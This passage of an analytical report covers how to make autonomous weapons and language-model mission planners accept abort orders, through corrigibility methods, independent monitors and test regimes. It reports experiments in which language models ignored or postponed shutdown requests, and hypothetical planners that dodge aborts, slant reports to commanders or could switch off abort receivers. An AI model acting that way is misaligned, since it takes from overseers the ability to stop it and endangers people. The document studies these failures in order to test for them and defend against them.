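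The easiest fix is to record aborted flights separately and estimate the completion rate from the rest. That estimate will be somewhat too optimistic if commanders tend to abort flights that were heading for trouble. Utility indifference requires the same separation, because its compensation term uses the mission's expected score when no abort order comes, and Neutrality+ requires the records to be sorted by when the order arrived. Both methods therefore suit a planner with a written objective, provided its data distinguish aborts from failures.

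### Learned policies, frozen before fielding

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly one of two aircraft in formation. The test aircraft would be either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new flight software. A separate monitor would prevent collisions, and a human safety pilot would be ready to take over. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a simulated X-62 towards another aircraft, and a monitor made the evasive manoeuvre.

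Once developers freeze such a network, they can only change its behavior by retraining it, so all three methods have to be applied during training. Safe interruptibility is the easiest to achieve, since developers can leave aborts out of the training, and this can be checked in the training record. It may not matter much for a network that only holds formation, since such a network can't make an abort order much less likely to arrive.

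Many learned components in weapons don't choose anything. According to the 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the Russian Lancet munition uses an Nvidia computing module to track targets on its own. A tracker estimates where the target is, and another program chooses what to do about it. Training the tracker to be neutral about shutdown would be wasted effort. But if the tracker mistakes a bus for a launcher, the commander may see no reason to send an abort order.

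### Planners built on language models

In February 2026 the American company Scout AI (2026) published a demonstration of Fury, a model that turns a commander's written objective into a mission for several vehicles. Fury drafts a plan and, once the commander approves it, gives a ground vehicle and several drones their tasks in ordinary language, monitors progress and adjusts the plan. It reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in the format the vehicle's interface accepts, without changing the flight controllers. TechSpot reported that a model with more than 100 billion parameters did the planning and delegated to models with around 10 billion on the vehicles, and that one drone then received "computational clearance" to detonate an explosive charge. The target was an unarmed truck. This was the company's own demonstration and doesn't show that any army has fielded the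 software.

A language model has no written utility function to which an engineer could add compensation, because what it learned in training is spread across all its parameters. Developers could have the model propose several plans and use a written formula to choose among them. Compensation in the formula would then affect the choice, but not which plans the model proposes.

DReST requires only a reward during training, not a formula. The two language models that Cullen and colleagues trained with it are about the size of the models that TechSpot describes on Scout AI's vehicles. But the training only made the models less willing to give something up to change when they would be shut down, and they were choosing between written options, which is very different from directing drones.

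Language models sometimes carry on after a stop order. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recorded coding tasks and gave seven models a way to check the sender's signature. The models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests in one set of tasks and 3.6 per cent in another, and the worst model in the worst set reached 11.7 per cent. In recorded sessions with real developers the rate was 1.4 per cent, and about 61 per cent of those failures came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. One model verified a shutdown order and then asked to postpone it because its finished work was "unsubmitted", although nobody had given it a score for finishing. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, the models that obeyed most often were also the easiest to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests hidden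 in the data it was reading, while Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of them but ignored nearly half of the genuine requests on the harder tasks.

Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) cites the more alarming figure that well-known language models reject military commanders' orders about 98 per cent of the time. It comes from a paper co-written by the founder of Edgerunner AI, which sells a competing product. Refusing to help with an attack is different from refusing to stop one, so the figure is little evidence of how models would respond to recall orders.

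*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a subtler failure, in which the agent accepts a correction and then plans around it. In an invented scenario, a commander tells eight surveillance drones to disregard a false target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The equivalent for an abort would be a planner that recalls the drone as ordered and sends another to the same target. A log that records only whether each drone obeyed would show the abort as a success.

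| Controller | Utility indifference | Safe interruptibility | POST and Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Nothing to change | Nothing to change | Nothing to change |
| Planner with a written objective | Add the compensation term. Holtman did so in a simulated car factory. | Matters only for estimates learned from past flights, which should exclude aborts. | Score the mission separately for each time at which an order could arrive. Thornley gives proofs. |
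| Learned policy, frozen | Add compensation to the training reward, using a learned estimate of the mission's value. | Train without aborts, or with an algorithm that ignores them. Leike and colleagues tested algorithms on small grids. | Train with DReST. Cullen and colleagues did so on small grids. |
| Language-model planner | No objective to adjust, unless a separate formula picks among the model's plans. | Keep aborts out of the reward in later training. The proofs do not cover such models. | Train with DReST. Cullen and colleagues did so on two small models with written choices. |

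The table cells that cite no one are based on theory alone. The trials in the table ran in simulation or on text, and the papers report no use of any of the three methods in a fielded or experimental weapon. Some fielded weapons may be safely interruptible by accident, because their developers' simulators never aborted a mission.

### How engineers make weapons stop today

Engineers who can't verify a complex controller can back it up with a simple one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a design called Simplex. A primary controller, which might be a neural network or a human pilot, does the flying. If a run-time monitor detects that some limit is about to be breached, a switch hands control to a verified backup controller. One school of thought holds that engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, not the primary controller. *Safety,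 Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

Mehmood and colleagues do not need to verify the backup controller in advance. Their system checks during operation that a safe sequence of commands is still available. If the primary controller's next command would leave none, the system rejects it and uses the last sequence that passed the check. The method uses no information about how either controller works internally. In one of their studies, it kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

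The best-known monitor in service is probably the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It contains no machine learning, and its designers made it act only after a human pilot would have acted. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more flexible monitor on the X-62 in September 2024. They express each limit as a number h that stays positive while the aircraft is within the limit, and if several limits apply they use the smallest number. The monitor then mixes the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The backup gets the weight

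λ = e^(−βh)

where β sets how sharply the monitor takes over. Far from a limit λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally, and at the limit it is 1. Over five flights the monitor passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break through the altitude floor and the edge of the permitted airspace.

That is good evidence that a separate component can restrain a controller that is working against it, but weaker evidence about how often the component fails, because a monitor that failed one time in six would still pass 14 independent tests about 8 per cent of the time. The guarantees also depend on a model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded less simply than the model assumed. In one test the pilot ended the experiment by taking over from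 the monitor, which a weapon's planner should not be able to do.

Singletary and colleagues enforced flight limits, but the same arithmetic applies to abort orders. Suppose the patrol aircraft may release a bomb only if the last genuine link signal is less than 10 seconds old, the aircraft is inside its area, and it has enough fuel left to reach the disposal area at sea. If the last signal is 4 seconds old, the link margin is 6 seconds. After six more seconds of silence the margin is 0, and the monitor locks the release whatever the other two margins are. A bomb is either released or not, so permission to use force needs a plain switch rather than blending. Blending could still suit the flight path, such as by turning the aircraft gradually as its fuel margin shrinks.

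Missiles and drones on test ranges carry a cruder device, a flight termination system, which normally has its own receiver and battery, separate from the guidance. If the vehicle strays, a range safety officer sends a coded command, and the system cuts the engine or fires a charge that breaks the vehicle up. American rules for commercial space launches require a design reliability of 0.999, at 95 per cent confidence, where a failure would be most dangerous. Engineers have to support that figure mostly with duplicated parts and component tests, because measuring it directly would take thousands of launches. The system can also work too slowly. When SpaceX's Starship first flew in April 2023, the termination charges fired, but the rocket flew on for about 40 seconds before it broke up.

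Range officials use antennas at surveyed sites, control the local radio spectrum and face no enemy, so their record doesn't transfer to a battlefield. Operational missiles generally fly without a termination system, partly because an enemy who learned the code could destroy them in flight.

Some loitering munitions have a wave-off function. An operator watches video from the munition as it dives and can order it to break off, after which it may circle and attack again. The American company AeroVironment advertises this for its Switchblade munitions. Wave-off allows an abort very late in the attack, but it needs a working link in both directions, to receive the video and send the order. An early Switchblade 600 that continued to its chosen target after losing the data link could not be waved off during that part of the flight. A manufacturer's demonstration without jamming can show that the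 function exists, but not how often it works under jamming.

### Does an independent device make the weapon's motives irrelevant?

The case for the device is strong because a separate circuit that removes the weapon's permission to use force can stop an attack no matter which action the planner scores highest. Engineers can build the circuit today and check it without understanding the planner, and it works equally well with a Harpy, a neural network or a language model. It also survives software updates that might erase trained neutrality. Sahoo, who worries mainly about language-model agents, likewise wants restrictions enforced outside the agent, by cutting off its access to tools when a measure of human control falls too low.

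An abort device acts only after an order reaches it. For a wave-off to succeed, somebody must notice the problem in time, the order must get through and the munition must obey. If these happen 90, 90 and 99 per cent of the time, the wave-off succeeds about 80 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99). A device that obeys 99.9 per cent of the time raises this only to about 81 per cent. If the software that selects what the operator sees reduces the chance of noticing from 90 to 50 per cent, the success rate falls to about 45 per cent, and the device's maintenance records would not show the drop.

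Current programmes are putting software in that position. Scout AI says that Fury combines telemetry and video into a live picture of the operation, and that it also redirects vehicles and sequences what they do next. So the software that plans the operation also produces the picture the commander uses to decide whether to stop it. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes an American programme for software that lets one operator "task, manage and understand" many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. CSIS reports that a single strike by a first-person-view drone in Ukraine now takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software that lets one person do all these jobs also removes several people who might have noticed the bus.

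The most capable planners will probably run somewhere other than on the weapon for a while. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* estimates that models as capable as today's best are at least one to three years from fitting on most drones, and it predicts that militaries will first run sophisticated autonomy on outside computers and a few large platforms. A monitor on a small drone would then act after software elsewhere had already chosen the drone, its route and its release time.

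This is a structural argument, and there is little evidence that planners exploit that position. Nothing in Scout AI's account suggests that Fury slanted the picture it gave, and Biyani and colleagues measured whether models stopped, not whether they misled the person who wanted them to stop. But a planner can do damage without misleading anyone, as in the case of the patrol aircraft, which sends accurate reports while flying its shadowed route.

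Soares and colleagues also think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a machine smarter than its designers may get around limits that looked solid to them. This objection has little force against a planner that only chooses among routes, since its choices cannot alter the arming circuit, but it has more force against one that can write instructions for any interface whose documentation it can read. If a drone's interface included the power setting of its abort receiver, such a planner could switch the receiver off with one ordinary instruction. An abort device is independent only if no instruction from the planner can reach it, and engineers have to check that for every vehicle they connect.

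A good monitor can also hide faults in the planner. If the planner tries to release its bomb without a fresh link signal on one flight in 20 and the monitor blocks every attempt, the mission statistics will show no improper releases. Engineers who count the blocked attempts will see that something is wrong with the planner before somebody installs it in a weapon with a weaker monitor.

On balance, the device should come first. It works without any theory of the planner's goals, and the methods need such a device anyway because a weapon that uses them would still let its own receiver decay. But the planner's motives are irrelevant only at the last step, and that step matters less as planners take over earlier decisions.

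### What a toy model can support

Soares and colleagues repeat in their conclusion that the shutdown button is a toy model, not a design to install, and add that whatever framework eventually captures corrigibility will probably look nothing like theirs. A weapons engineer could reasonably conclude that the theorems have no bearing on aircraft.

The paper's negative results carry over to real systems better than its positive ones. Theorem 6, on the neglect of abort equipment, is an example. A real aircraft has thousands of options where the model has two, but if it maximises a compensated score, it will still rank any pair like the model's in the same way, so the fault remains.

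The proof that a compensated agent gives up nothing to change the chance of an abort order assumes that it calculates the compensation exactly, but a real planner has to estimate it. Suppose the estimate is too low by e on both routes. If the chance of an abort is 0.4 on the open route and 0.1 on the shadowed route, the open route is worth 10 − 0.4e and the shadowed route 9 − 0.1e, so the aircraft switches to the shadowed route once e exceeds about 3.3. That margin is comfortable, but if the shadowed route lowered the mission's value by only 0.1, an error of about 0.33 would be enough, and a planner could easily be wrong by 3 per cent about a mission worth 10. In a real weapon, compensation therefore reduces the incentive to avoid abort orders by an amount that depends on how well the planner predicts its own success.

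The toy model also leaves out things that make a weapon easier to handle than a general machine. Soares and colleagues want such a machine to accept any correction, including changes to its goals, but a recallable weapon only has to accept a short list of orders during one flight, and its builders can give it an actual switch.

### Dividing the work

| Task | What has to do it |
|---|---|
| Remove permission to use force when a genuine order arrives | Monitor |
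| Keep the receiver powered, hold back recovery fuel, and block the release of drones that fail their link check | Monitor |
| Stay where reception meets the mission plan's minimum | Monitor |
| Choose among permitted routes and release times without favouring those that lose orders | Objective or training |
| Avoid provoking aborts | Objective or training |
| Give the commander a picture that the planner has not shaped | Neither |
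| Withdraw target data already sent to another weapon | Neither |
| Notice the bus and decide to abort | Neither |

The monitor and the planner's objective both affect which route is chosen. Suppose the mission plan requires that at least 90 per cent of orders get through, and the monitor permits two routes, with reception rates of 99 and 91 per cent. If 100 missions include 40 aborts, the better route misses about 0.4 of them and the worse one 3.6, and a planner with an incentive to avoid orders will tend to choose the worse one. The monitor limits the loss to an average of four aborts at most, and compensation or neutrality removes the incentive to choose the route with worse reception. If the planner is a language model with no objective to adjust, human mission planners can raise the minimum or offer it only routes with similar reception.

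Giving the commander an accurate picture is the hardest task to assign. Training can make slanted reports less likely, but compensation and neutrality both leave some incentive to influence which missions get stopped, and a monitor that checks fuel and signal age can't detect a slanted summary. The practical answer is for the drone to send some of its raw video straight to the commander over a second channel, so that the planning software can't select or summarise it. That takes bandwidth, which is scarcest under jamming, so a buyer might ask for a single still image of the target shortly before the last abort point.

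The network and the receiving battery are responsible for withdrawing target data, so they need their own abort order and monitor. A person decides whether to abort, and needs enough time and few enough screens to make that decision. The people who set the number of drones per operator affect how many aborts succeed at least as much as the engineers who build the switch.

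## Testing whether a weapon will accept an abort order

A buyer has to find out whether a weapon aborts when ordered to, and whether the possibility of an abort order changes its behavior beforehand. An ordinary functional test covers only the first question. The crew launches the weapon over a range, sends an abort order at a planned moment and checks that it turns back. The patrol aircraft would pass every time, because it obeys every order it receives and a range with clear reception has no route with blocked reception for it to prefer.

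### Stopping when told

One or two flights may be enough to show that a fixed program's abort code works. Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, so a planner built on one needs a more thorough test. In October 2026, Biyani and colleagues published a method that turns any recorded agent run into such a test. They cut off the log of a task at some point, insert an order to stop, and record what the model under test does next. The log can come from a different model. The model under test can stop, postpone, refuse, or request verification of the order's signature. The software blocks any further work it proposes.

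The tests covered Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6 and three Chinese models, Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The logs came from three collections: 50 software repairs, 50 command-line tasks and 50 recorded sessions of developers working with a coding agent. Each log was cut at ten points and tested with six versions of the stop request, which made 3,000 tests per model for each collection and 63,000 in total.

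The overall failure rates were between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent, depending on the collection, but failure varied widely with the model and the wording of the order. In the developer sessions, the models failed to comply with 2.7 per cent of plain requests to stop but only 0.3 per cent of notices that somebody had cancelled the task. Qwen failed on 18.2 per cent of the plain requests. In one case, Kimi was told to stop because its budget was nearly spent, and it treated this as a reason to finish quickly. A weapon's testers should therefore try every form of abort order that a commander might use, including orders that give a reason.

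The failure rate also depended on when the request came, but not in a consistent direction. On the software repairs, failures rose from 0.3 per cent of requests early in the log to 1.2 per cent near the end, partly because models said they had nearly finished. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's failures fell from 21.6 per cent at the start to 2.9 per cent at the end, mostly because it called fewer requests suspicious. Testers therefore can't assume that a weapon will be either harder or easier to stop in the last minute of an attack.

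Models openly postponed or refused the request in only 17 per cent of failures on the software repair tasks and 29 per cent on the command-line tasks. In most of the other failures, they issued their next command as if no request had arrived. An engineer who searched a weapon's log for refusals would miss most failures of this kind, so testers need to score what the weapon does after the order.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their test. It covered only software work and six kinds of request, and the models pursued goals given in their instructions, not goals they might have picked up in training. A reply that accepts the stop doesn't show that the process has ended for good. Most importantly for a weapon, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a stop request would get a perfect score. They suggest that future tests give the agent some influence over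 whether and when the request is sent.

### Four tests of what the weapon does beforehand

Testers can use a simulator, with no live munitions, to test whether a weapon will accept an abort order. They should run each test on the planner alone and again on the complete weapon. If a monitor keeps the receiver switched on, a test of the complete weapon shows that the monitor works, but not what the planner would have done without it.

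The simplest test is to run every mission twice with the same terrain, weather, target and random numbers, changing only the chance of an abort given in the mission file, from zero to 0.4. Testers compare everything the weapon does before an order could arrive, including its route, height, release time, radio settings and messages. The weapon fails if its plan has worse reception or an earlier release when an abort is possible. The patrol aircraft flies the open route when the chance is zero and the shadowed route when it is 0.4. The compensated and neutral aircraft should fly the open route both times, unless the compensation is badly wrong or the neutral aircraft's designers forgot that an aborted flight may last as long as a completed one.

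Runs can also differ by chance if the planner makes random choices, so testers should check whether the changes go in the same direction. If the plan changes in five pairs of runs and reception gets worse in all five, chance alone would produce that result about once in 32 attempts.

A learned policy may have no mission file for testers to edit. If it has learned to link aborts to cues in its surroundings, such as a supervising aircraft nearby, the two runs have to differ in those cues. Paired runs will still miss a fixed habit of flying through valleys, which appears in both runs. To detect such a habit, developers can train several copies with aborts in the simulator and several without, then compare their routes. Copies trained with a safely interruptible algorithm should fly much the same routes either way, while copies trained with ordinary Sarsa should fly through the valleys more if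 they saw aborts.

The next test offers the weapon a way to make an abort less likely that takes extra time or fuel, such as a detour out of radio range. The detour has no other use, so taking it is a bad result. Leike and colleagues built a small version of this test in 2017, an off-switch grid in which one algorithm learned to walk four extra steps to disable the switch.

Testers can measure a weapon's incentive to avoid an abort by how many points it will give up to make one less likely. They start with a detour that loses few points and increase the loss until the weapon declines. If the detour cuts the chance of an abort from 0.4 to 0.1, the original patrol aircraft will accept a loss of up to about 3.3 points out of 10. The compensated aircraft should accept no loss, but if its planner sets the compensation too low by e, it will accept up to 0.3e. A limit of 0.15 points therefore indicates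 an error of about 0.5. A neutral aircraft should also accept no loss, but the small language models that Cullen and colleagues trained still put a probability of 0.2 to 0.3 on accepting one.

Testers should also offer the aircraft a route that has bad reception but is slightly better for the mission. Every version of the aircraft will take it, so that choice isn't evidence of a motive to avoid aborts. The test does show mission planners where they need to set a minimum standard of reception.

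Another test checks whether the weapon will give up a little mission value to keep the abort channel working. Powering the receiver might take 0.1 points of mission value, or a drone might need a short link check before release. The weapon fails if it lets the receiver go dead, releases the drone unchecked or does not report a fault. This would expose the best-known weakness of utility indifference, which is that it gives the weapon no reason to maintain the channel. Aircraft with shutdown-neutral preferences and safely interruptible learners share this weakness. The receiver must carry only abort orders, because if it also carries target updates, the weapon will maintain it for the sake of the mission and pass for the wrong reason. Maintaining the receiver must also reduce mission value, since otherwise it may stay on by chance.

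In the last test, testers give the aircraft a mission that is likely to fail and see whether it invites an abort. They tell it that the launcher is at the site only half the time, let it plan its flight and its reports, and put the same number of simulated civilians near the site whether or not the launcher is there. If the aircraft warns of civilians at 40 of 100 empty sites but at only 3 of 100 sites with a launcher, it is using the warning to get its failed missions stopped. Aborts that follow a truthful report of an empty site don't count against it.

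The simulation has to begin before the aircraft knows whether the site is empty, because a compensated aircraft gains only if it arranges the false alarm in advance. Testers can also run the reverse case, in which headquarters would want to capture an unusually valuable target, and check whether the aircraft's pictures become less clear. A simulated operator who aborts at any mention of civilians is enough to reveal the incentive, but testers need human operators to find out whether the messages would fool a person.

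The theory predicts these results for the planner alone:

| Test | Original aircraft | Compensated aircraft | Safely interruptible learner | Neutral aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired scenarios | Fails when aborts are common | Passes if the compensation is accurate | Passes | Passes if designers group missions by when an order arrives |
| Costly evasion | Fails | Passes if the compensation is accurate | Passes | Passes if training removed the whole incentive |
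| Cheap upkeep | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Failing mission | Passes, but may hide bad news when a mission is going well | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Holtman's design, which heavily penalizes losing the ability to stop, should pass all four tests if its planner estimates values accurately and its shutdown goal counts everything the weapon controls. Failing the upkeep test is unsurprising for the other designs, and a separate monitor can make up for it. It is more worrying if a compensated or neutral aircraft fails the costly evasion test, because its method is meant to prevent exactly that behavior.

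### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon passes every trial. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A weapon that fails to accept one abort order in 100 has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. So after 300 clean trials, testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To support a rate below 0.1 per cent they need about 3,000, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of clean trials. If testers want to allow for one failure and still support the 1 per cent figure, they have to plan for about 473 trials from the start. At one live flight a day, 3,000 trials would take more than eight years, so most of them have to be simulated.

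Testers are most likely to break the assumption that trials are independent. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, four of the seven models had no failures in 3,000 tests each on the developer sessions. If those tests were independent, they would support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But all 3,000 came from the same 50 sessions, and Biyani and colleagues group each session's responses when they calculate their margins of error. If a model tended to respond the same way throughout a session, its results would be equivalent to closer to 50 trials, which support only a rate below about 6 per cent. Likewise, 300 simulated flights down one valley with slightly different winds might amount to one or two independent trials.

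Even 3,000 independent trials support a claim only about the conditions testers sampled. If every trial of the patrol aircraft took place in a theatre where commanders abort one mission in ten, the aircraft would pass them all, yet it would take the shadowed route on every flight in a theatre where they abort one in five. The test result would be accurate for the first theatre, but the failure rate depends on the theatre as well as the weapon.

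Language models have shown the same sensitivity. With the signature check available, Fable 5 had a failure rate of 0.0 per cent on the command-line tasks. In 300 tests without the check and its accompanying instructions, the rate was 23 per cent. A developer who tested it only with the check could have reported almost perfect obedience, but an army that connected it to an older radio without signatures would have seen far more failures.

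An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions deliberately. Suppose the aircraft loses abort orders in one out of every 1,000 arrangements of hills and jammers. It has about a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 random trials. An enemy who discovers such an arrangement can recreate it around every site worth defending, and the failure rate there would approach 100 per cent. No number of random trials puts a useful limit on the failure rate an enemy can cause. Testers need an opposing team that studies the weapon and searches for conditions that make it fail. The team produces a list of the failures it found and how much effort each took, and the list goes out of date when the enemy gets new equipment.

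A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The software repairs and command-line tasks scored above 0.9 even before the stop request appeared. The developer sessions scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 average for a reference set of transcripts from real use. These scores measure how the transcripts look to the judging models, not whether the tested models noticed the test. Still, they suggest that testers should build weapon simulations from recordings of real patrols, including the radio noise and the long periods when nothing happens.

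Simpler systems can't detect that they are being tested, but a neural network may still behave differently in a simulator because simulated terrain doesn't look like real terrain. Testers should therefore repeat a sample of the simulated trials on a range with an unarmed aircraft and check that it makes the same choices.

### Who would run the tests

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the main independent tester of American weapons. Under the Department of Defense directive of 2023, it oversees standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, judges whether the weapons on its oversight list have met them, and approves test plans for the largest programmes. The armed services must also test every autonomous weapon, including those not on the list. The testing has to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which would cover the patrol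 aircraft's tendency to favour high ground. After the first round of operational testing, software changes need further tests to make sure that critical safety features still work.

The Senate's draft defence bill would put part of this into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would make the test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. It would also require weapons to record their target selection data and logic, which would help testers compare a weapon's messages with the information it had at the time. But nobody can check whether a weapon behaves "as anticipated" before an abort order unless its specification describes how it should behave, so a buyer who wants the four tests has to write them into the requirement.

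According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to take up the bill, short of the votes needed, and the House narrowly passed its own version on 22 July. The bill was still in dispute on 12 November, when Ioanes's *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (2026) reported a fight over another provision.

Meanwhile the test office has shrunk. In *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Department of War requests $112.4 million for operational testing in fiscal 2027, down from $336.1 million the year before. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the congressional watchdog GAO, shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator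 Elizabeth Warren (2026), gives the starting number of posts as 126.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the reduction. In the order, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, he called some of the office's work "redundant, nonessential" and said the office slows the delivery of good weapons. Former senior defence officials told the magazine that the cut might speed up fielding but could remove critical independent oversight. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

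The letter from Congress quotes a GAO finding that the armed services may be using a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, partly to avoid operational testing. In February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route were on the test office's list. The directive still requires testing for an autonomous weapon bought this way, but the service that wants the weapon would then judge the results. The public would also find it harder to learn of problems, since the letter says all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July.

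Developers can run thousands of simulated flights themselves, so a small test office could still do a lot, but it has to choose the scenarios itself. A developer who knows them in advance can train the weapon until it passes, and passing is then weak evidence of how the weapon would behave in other scenarios. An independent tester has to keep some scenarios secret and replace them once the developer has seen them. That takes few people, but they need to understand both learned planners and electronic warfare. The letter asks the Pentagon whether the office still has enough expertise in electronic warfare.

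### When a failure should end a programme

Wood thinks a failure found in testing should lead to a repair. He cites six F-22 fighters that crossed the international date line over the Pacific in 2007 and lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications. They got home, and engineers soon fixed the software. Wood then imagines that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had known of the fault at a time when any setback brought calls to cancel the aircraft. The company could have kept the F-22 away from the date line, and the fault would have stayed hidden until a war took the aircraft across it. He concludes that punishing failure makes teams reveal fewer errors without making them better engineers.

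The argument is especially strong for the tests above, because a developer can make any of them easy. An aircraft that tends to hide behind high ground will pass every time over flat country. If one bad result could cancel the programme, the developer would have a strong reason to ask for tests over flat country, and a small test office might not notice.

Wood accepts that some programmes should end. If developers can't remove a problem, he says, the authorities must decide whether they can reduce the risk enough or should scrap the project. He considers some failures intolerable, especially in weapons already in service, but doesn't say how to recognise them. For abort orders, it seems reasonable to ask whether the developer can explain the failure and whether the repair works in scenarios the developer has never seen. If a planner switches off its receiver to save power, the cause is clear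 and a wiring change fixes it. The case for ending the programme is stronger if a planner still sacrifices performance to avoid aborts in new scenarios after two rounds of retraining, because the retraining has probably taught it to pass particular tests. Even then, the programme might survive if the developer replaces the planner with a simpler one that chooses among a few approved routes.

Without such a limit, a faulty weapon can pass if its developer submits it enough times. A weapon that fails in one scenario out of 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its developer makes ineffective changes and submits it ten times, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. Testers should therefore report every attempt and restart the count of clean trials after each change to the planner. Each repair then requires another 300 trials, and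 a developer who can explain a fault before trying to fix it will need fewer trials overall.
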